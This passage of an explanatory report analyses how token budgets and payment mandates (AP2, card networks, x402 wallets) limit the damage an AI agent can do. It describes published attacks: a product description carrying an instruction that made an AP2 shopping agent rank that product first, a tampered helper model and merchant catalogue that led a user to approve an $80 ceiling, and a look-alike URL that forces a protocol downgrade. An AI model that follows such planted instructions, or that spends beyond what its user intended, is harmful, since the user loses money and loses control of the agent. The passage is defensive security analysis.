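Their formula requires at least 19 recorded tasks for each kind of work and each model. Failed recordings count as needing unlimited tokens, so the calculation breaks down if more than about 5% fail. Yet the agents completed only 76% to 86% of ordinary test tasks, and the paper doesn't explain how the recordings stayed under that limit. Perhaps the researchers repeated tasks until the agents succeeded.

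### What the experiments measured

The tests used 569 tasks from a customer-service benchmark, covering an airline, a shop, a telephone company, a bank and a small practice set. The researchers used 354 tasks to set token allowances, 88 to choose settings and 127 for the final test. They compared the full system with an agent that had the same list of steps but no allowances, gateway or recovery. The table shows how the system changed token use for Qwen and a second model, DeepSeek, without an attack and under the strongest version of each attack.

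| Condition | Qwen3.8-Flash | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | +0.2% | −1.4% |
| Padding added up to four times | −23% | −14% |
| One result of 512 kilobytes | −77% | −74% |
| Four false timeout errors | −5% | −8% |

The system added almost no overhead overall, although token use with Qwen rose by 9% on telephone-company tasks and fell by 20% on banking tasks. Without an attack, the task completion rate with DeepSeek rose from 83% to 86%, or about four tasks. Under the strongest attacks, the full system with DeepSeek used fewer tokens but completed fewer tasks than the comparison agent. With Qwen, the recovery pool rescued 77% of eligible interrupted steps under padding, 81% under oversized results and 59% under false errors.

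Chen and colleagues didn't test a simple alternative, such as one cap for the whole task together with a size limit on tool results, which might have achieved much of the 77% reduction. They also didn't test an endless loop. The attack sent at most four false errors, and the comparison agent already had limits on steps and running time. The token accounting would stop a loop like those in Khan's collection, but the experiment doesn't show how much sooner it would do so than a plain step limit.

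### Assumptions behind the design

The steps must be known before the task starts. That suits a company that handles the same few requests every day, but a customer with an unusual problem may need a step that nobody wrote down. The agent can't add it, so the request has to go to a person.

As with milestone checks, the host also needs records that an attacker can't change. Even then, a confirmed step can be the wrong one. For example, an agent can record a valid return for the wrong kettle, so Chen and colleagues judge the task's final result separately.

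The guarantee holds only if the gateway is intact and the agent has no way around it. The gateway holds the keys to the models and tools, so an attacker who took it over could change the token counts and use every key. Even without an attack, an agent running on an employee's laptop with its own API key would bypass the gateway. The AI company must also enforce the output limit, because if a call uses more tokens than its reservation, the gateway stops the task only after the call has already used them.

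### Open-ended browsing

The toner task fits this design only partly, because there is no trusted record of whether the agent compared enough shops. Answering a question such as "which printer should we buy next?" involves no known steps and leaves no record to check. The host could treat the whole search as one step with one allowance, but that is just a spending cap with budget reserved before each call. Normal runs would not help much in setting the cap, since one question may take three pages and another 60.

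The accounting still works for such a task, because it depends only on tokens and prices. The program can reserve budget before each call, count all the agents together and stop at a fixed total, but it can't tell a long, useful search from a wasteful one. Anhaia suggests stopping an agent that sends the same request twice. This would catch many accidental loops, but it would miss two agents that reword their questions, or a page that keeps offering new links. SC Media's *Simulation highlights OWASP LLM Top 10 risk of unbounded consumption* describes a deliberately poisoned source that kept offering new links and drew an agent without limits into 500 calls.

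A partly finished research task can still be useful, unlike a partly finished order. When a run reaches about 80% of its budget, TokenOps switches to a cheaper model and tells the agent to answer from what it has. In 27 trials on two other agent systems, Microsoft's controls reduced the average cost from 6.8 cents to 1.4 cents, and 26 runs finished within the cap instead of 18. The comparison was with no controls at all, and it didn't measure whether the answers were correct. An operator could also reserve enough of the budget for the final answer, as the recovery pool does for failed steps, so that the agent always has the tokens to report what it found and which shops it didn't reach.

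## Spending limits on agents that make purchases

Token budgets cap what an agent costs to run, but an agent that shops also spends its user's money. That spending needs separate limits that a payment company can enforce outside the model. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open standard for recording such limits so that shops and payment companies can check them. Google announced it in September 2025 and released version 0.2 in April 2026, which added support for purchases made while the user is away. The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* reports that Google handed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group known for its work on passkeys.

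### What the user signs

AP2 records the user's permission in mandates, which are digitally signed documents. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, and it stops matching if anyone changes the text. The shop checks the checkout mandate, which covers what the agent may buy. The credential provider (the company that supplies the card or account details) checks the payment mandate, and so does the card network if there is one. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires all these checks to run in ordinary code, even at companies that use language models for other work.

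If the user is present, the agent fills a basket and the shop signs the final order. The user then sees the order and price on an approval screen that no language model may control, and signs both mandates there. Each mandate contains a code calculated from the shop's signed order, so neither can be used for a different order.

If the user will be absent, they sign open mandates in advance. These contain conditions instead of a finished order. When the agent finds an order that seems to fit, it signs closed mandates for it with its own key. The shop and the payment companies check the closed mandates against the user's conditions. According to AP2's *Flow Examples*, the shop or the credential provider can also ask the user to come back and approve the final order.

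AP2's *Payment Mandate* and AP2's *Checkout Mandate* define these conditions:

| Limit | Where the user signs it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Highest price for one purchase | Payment mandate, `amount_range` | Credential provider, card network |
| Total over several purchases | Payment mandate, `budget` | Credential provider, card network |
| How often the agent may pay | Payment mandate, `agent_recurrence` | Credential provider, card network |
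| Permitted shops | Payment mandate, `allowed_payees` | Credential provider, card network |
| Permitted shops | Checkout mandate, `allowed_merchants` | The shop |
| Permitted products and quantities | Checkout mandate, `line_items` | The shop |
| Expiry | Both mandates, `exp` | Whoever receives the mandate |

The user can list permitted shops in either mandate, but listing them in the payment mandate gives better protection because a dishonest shop could skip its own check. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task, and the mandates in its examples last an hour.

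Some details could weaken the limits. The specification gives the highest price in cents, but one of its examples is 100.50, and it gives no unit for the total budget. If one program writes 5000 to mean $50 and another reads it as dollars, the limit becomes $5,000. Enforcing the budget also requires a running total of payments. If a user allows cards from two credential providers, each provider sees only its own payments unless they share a total.

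AP2 treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker, yet relies on the agent's side not to use one open mandate for several orders at once. AP2's *Implementation Considerations* suggests having ordinary code check each closed mandate before signing it. Without such code, a compromised agent with direct use of the signing key could ignore the rule against reuse, and the payment companies would have to notice the duplicates.

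### Agent cards and pay-per-request wallets

Visa and Mastercard apply limits inside the card network. Visa issues each agent its own token, a substitute for the real card number, and uses a passkey to confirm that an instruction to buy came from the user. PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents ‘Intelligent Commerce’ Superpowers* reports that users can set dollar limits, merchant categories or approval prompts in Visa's network. A category is much broader than a list of shops, so if the office with the toner agent allowed all stationery shops, an attacker who registered as one could charge the card.

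Mastercard introduced Agent Pay for Machines in June 2026. Businesses use it to set permitted purchases and spending limits for their agents, and Mastercard enforces both at payment. The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments* describes a completed pilot in Singapore and a separate live purchase in which a consumer's agent bought a cup of coffee. The coffee purchase used Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google to record what the consumer authorised.

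x402 is a protocol for small payments between programs. It takes its name from 402, the web's status code for "Payment Required". An agent that requests a paid service receives a price, and its wallet pays, typically in a digital currency tied to the dollar. The main limits are in the wallet. In Coinbase's documentation, the user might allow $0.05 per payment and $5 per session, and the agent can't change either figure. The agent can pay only x402 services, not arbitrary addresses, but an attacker could presumably set up a paid service and collect up to 100 payments per session.

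Fireblocks' *x402 agent spending controls* explains that its payment program contains no spending cap. Separate policy rules enforce the limits, and the agent can never spend more than the account balance. Circle's *Custom policies* describes a wallet that requires per-transaction, daily, weekly and monthly caps when the user sets a general limit. Circle confirms changes with a code sent by email, so a compromised agent that can read that mailbox could request a higher limit and fetch the code itself.

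A cap also doesn't guarantee that the agent gets what it pays for. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2026) demonstrates attacks that produced either service without payment or payment without service.

### The worst loss under three limits

Suppose an agent has a limit of $50 per purchase, a limit of $200 per day and a list of ten permitted shops. If a compromised agent makes n purchases over d days, the most it can spend is:

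loss ≤ the smaller of $50 × n and $200 × d

| Length of the takeover | Purchases | Largest loss | Limit that binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One purchase | 1 | $50 | Per purchase |
| One day | 4 | $200 | Daily |
| One evening, past midnight | 8 | $400 | Daily, used twice |
| One week, unnoticed | 28 | $1,400 | Daily, used seven times |

If a $200 daily limit resets at midnight, an agent can spend $400 in one evening, $200 before midnight and $200 after. A limit on any 24-hour period would hold that total to $200. With a midnight reset, a seven-day period that starts at midday includes parts of eight calendar days, so the agent could spend $1,600.

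After the first purchase, the $50 limit per purchase no longer reduces the total loss, because the agent can buy again. But it forces the attacker to place four orders a day instead of one to take $200, which gives the user more chances to notice. The loss is $50 if the user gets a message after every purchase and stops the agent at the first strange one, and $6,000 if they notice only when a card statement arrives after 30 days. A weekly cap of $400, which Circle's wallet could enforce, would reduce the loss from $1,400 to $400 over a week in which the user notices nothing.

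The daily cap also limits the average loss. If an agent reads ten hostile pages a day through a filter that misses 1% of them, the earlier formula for repeated attempts gives a 9.6% chance of a takeover each day. Since the agent can lose at most $200 a day, the average loss is no more than about $19 a day.

AP2 has no condition for a daily total, so a user would have to approximate one. They could sign a $200 budget that expires after a day, but they would have to sign a new mandate every morning. A $1,400 budget for the week needs only one signature, but a compromised agent could spend all of it on the first day. They could also allow one purchase a day of up to $50, which limits the week's loss to $350 but delays any second order until the next day. AP2 lets companies define new conditions, so one could add a daily total, but every company that checks the mandate would have to support it.

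### What the list of shops changes

The list of ten shops limits who can receive the money, though it doesn't reduce any figure in the table. The credential provider refuses payments to unlisted shops, including the attacker's own, which a compromised agent could otherwise pay $200 a day. The agent can still order four wrong $50 items a day from listed shops, but the user may be able to return them and reduce the loss.

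The attacker can still profit in other ways. None of AP2's conditions covers the delivery address, so a compromised agent could buy headphones from a listed shop and have them sent to the attacker. Listing a marketplace is also risky. It may appear in the mandate as one merchant while a hidden seller supplies the goods (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond the Mandate*), and an attacker could become one of its sellers.

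A listed shop can also overcharge. If a cartridge normally costs $30 and the shop charges $49, the user loses $19 without the purchase exceeding any limit. A cap close to the expected price reduces the possible loss. Caps on each account don't limit an attacker's total gain across accounts. An attacker who gets one $50 order from each of 1,000 agents takes $50,000, while each user sees a single ordinary-looking purchase.

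AP2's product condition can stop some wrong purchases. The user signs a list of acceptable product codes and quantities, and the shop refuses anything else. This works for reordering a known cartridge. It is harder to use when the agent has to find the product, because the codes are often a shop's own stock numbers, which nobody can list before the search. The agent also drafts the conditions, so if a hostile page has taken it over, it can write in the wrong code, and the user has to notice this on the approval screen.

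### Attacks that leave every signature valid

In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026) tested whether text in a product description could influence an AP2 shopping agent. They built the agent on Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, and used the version of AP2 in which the user is present. In every trial, the user asked for outdoor basketball shoes. The attacker was a merchant who could write only product descriptions and who put an instruction in one of them to rank that product first.

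The product came first in all ten trials with the instruction and in none of the ten without it. In six of the trials with the instruction, the ranking clearly contradicted the user's preferences. In the other four, the product partly matched the request, so the effect was harder to separate from an ordinary recommendation. The attack didn't alter the mandates, which remained valid. An order for the promoted shoes could also pass a price cap and a list of allowed shops, as long as the merchant was on the list.

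Ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true rate as low as about 70%, and the researchers tested one request on one model. They measured rankings, not completed purchases, and had no real users who might have rejected the shoes. In a separate test, a malicious user asked the agent for other customers' data and got some in two of ten trials, a leak that spending limits don't affect.

Aviv and colleagues attacked the limit itself. They built their own test system because no complete public AP2 deployment existed. In one demonstration, a user who plans to be absent asks for a camera costing at most $50. The attack then works like this:

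1. The agent includes a helper model that compares the draft mandate with the user's request. A change to its prompt has made it accept differences that seem to have a good reason.
2. The merchant's catalogue claims that a $50 purchase may need up to $80 of headroom. Its price tool returns a range of $50 to $80 and names no payee.
3. The agent drafts a payment mandate with an $80 ceiling and no list of permitted payees. The helper model raises no objection.
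4. The approval screen shows the $80 ceiling and the missing list, described as checkout headroom. The user signs.
5. The merchant charges $80 for the same camera, and the payment passes every check.

The researchers recommend that ordinary code on the approval screen reject any ceiling above the user's limit. That code needs a copy of the limit that doesn't come from the agent. A standing cap in a wallet or card network would provide one, and a $50 cap there would also have blocked the charge directly.

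The demonstration works only if the faulty prompt is already in place, and the researchers gave no success rates for their attacks. They listed 48 threats to AP2 and rated eight as high risk. One of these used a web address with the digit 1 in place of the letter l to make the agent fall back to AP2's first version, which lacks the newer protections against reusing a mandate. Exact matching stops this trick, just as it stops look-alike domains from passing an allowlist.

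The signed records can help in a dispute, but in the camera case they would show that the user approved $80. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) similarly argues that the records don't help when an agent buys something its user didn't approve.

American Express plans to protect cardholders from charges caused by agent errors. According to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026), the protection may not cover subjective requests, such as one for the "best" product. Product rankings are easiest to manipulate for these requests, because nobody can prove that the agent chose wrongly.

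### Whether to ask the user every time

Chrome's agent is designed to pause before a payment, and AP2 has the user approve the final order when they are present. A person can catch an order that passes every automatic check, such as one for the wrong shoes at an acceptable price. In an August 2026 survey reported by ABC Money, 58% of respondents feared that an agent would buy the wrong item and 60% feared overspending.

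Coinbase argues that approval prompts defeat the purpose of an agent. PYMNTS's *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents* quotes its complaint that agents are "stuck waiting for human approval at every financial decision point". Prompts also become a weaker safeguard when they are frequent, as Anthropic found with its coding agent. Ryan Galluzzo of the US standards agency NIST similarly warned of "consent exhaustion", according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*.

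Much of this disagreement comes from differences in payment size. An agent that spends $5 in five-cent payments would need 100 approvals, and few people would read that many. The agent with the $50 and $200 limits could spend its daily allowance with four approvals.

The benefit depends on how carefully the user reads. Suppose the compromised agent tries to place four bad $50 orders in a day, and the user stops the agent at the first one they notice. If they notice each bad order half the time, the average loss falls from $200 to about $47. If they notice one in ten, it falls only to about $155. These figures treat the user's response to each prompt as independent. A user who accepts the first bad order will probably accept a similar second one, so real losses would be higher.

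Many companies require approval only for purchases above a certain amount, and Fireblocks includes such a step in its controls. An attacker can avoid this step by splitting the spending into smaller orders. If the agent asks only about orders over $20, it can place ten $20 orders and reach the $200 daily limit without asking. The program should also ask when the day's unapproved spending passes a set total. If that total were $40, the agent could place two $20 orders before it had to ask.
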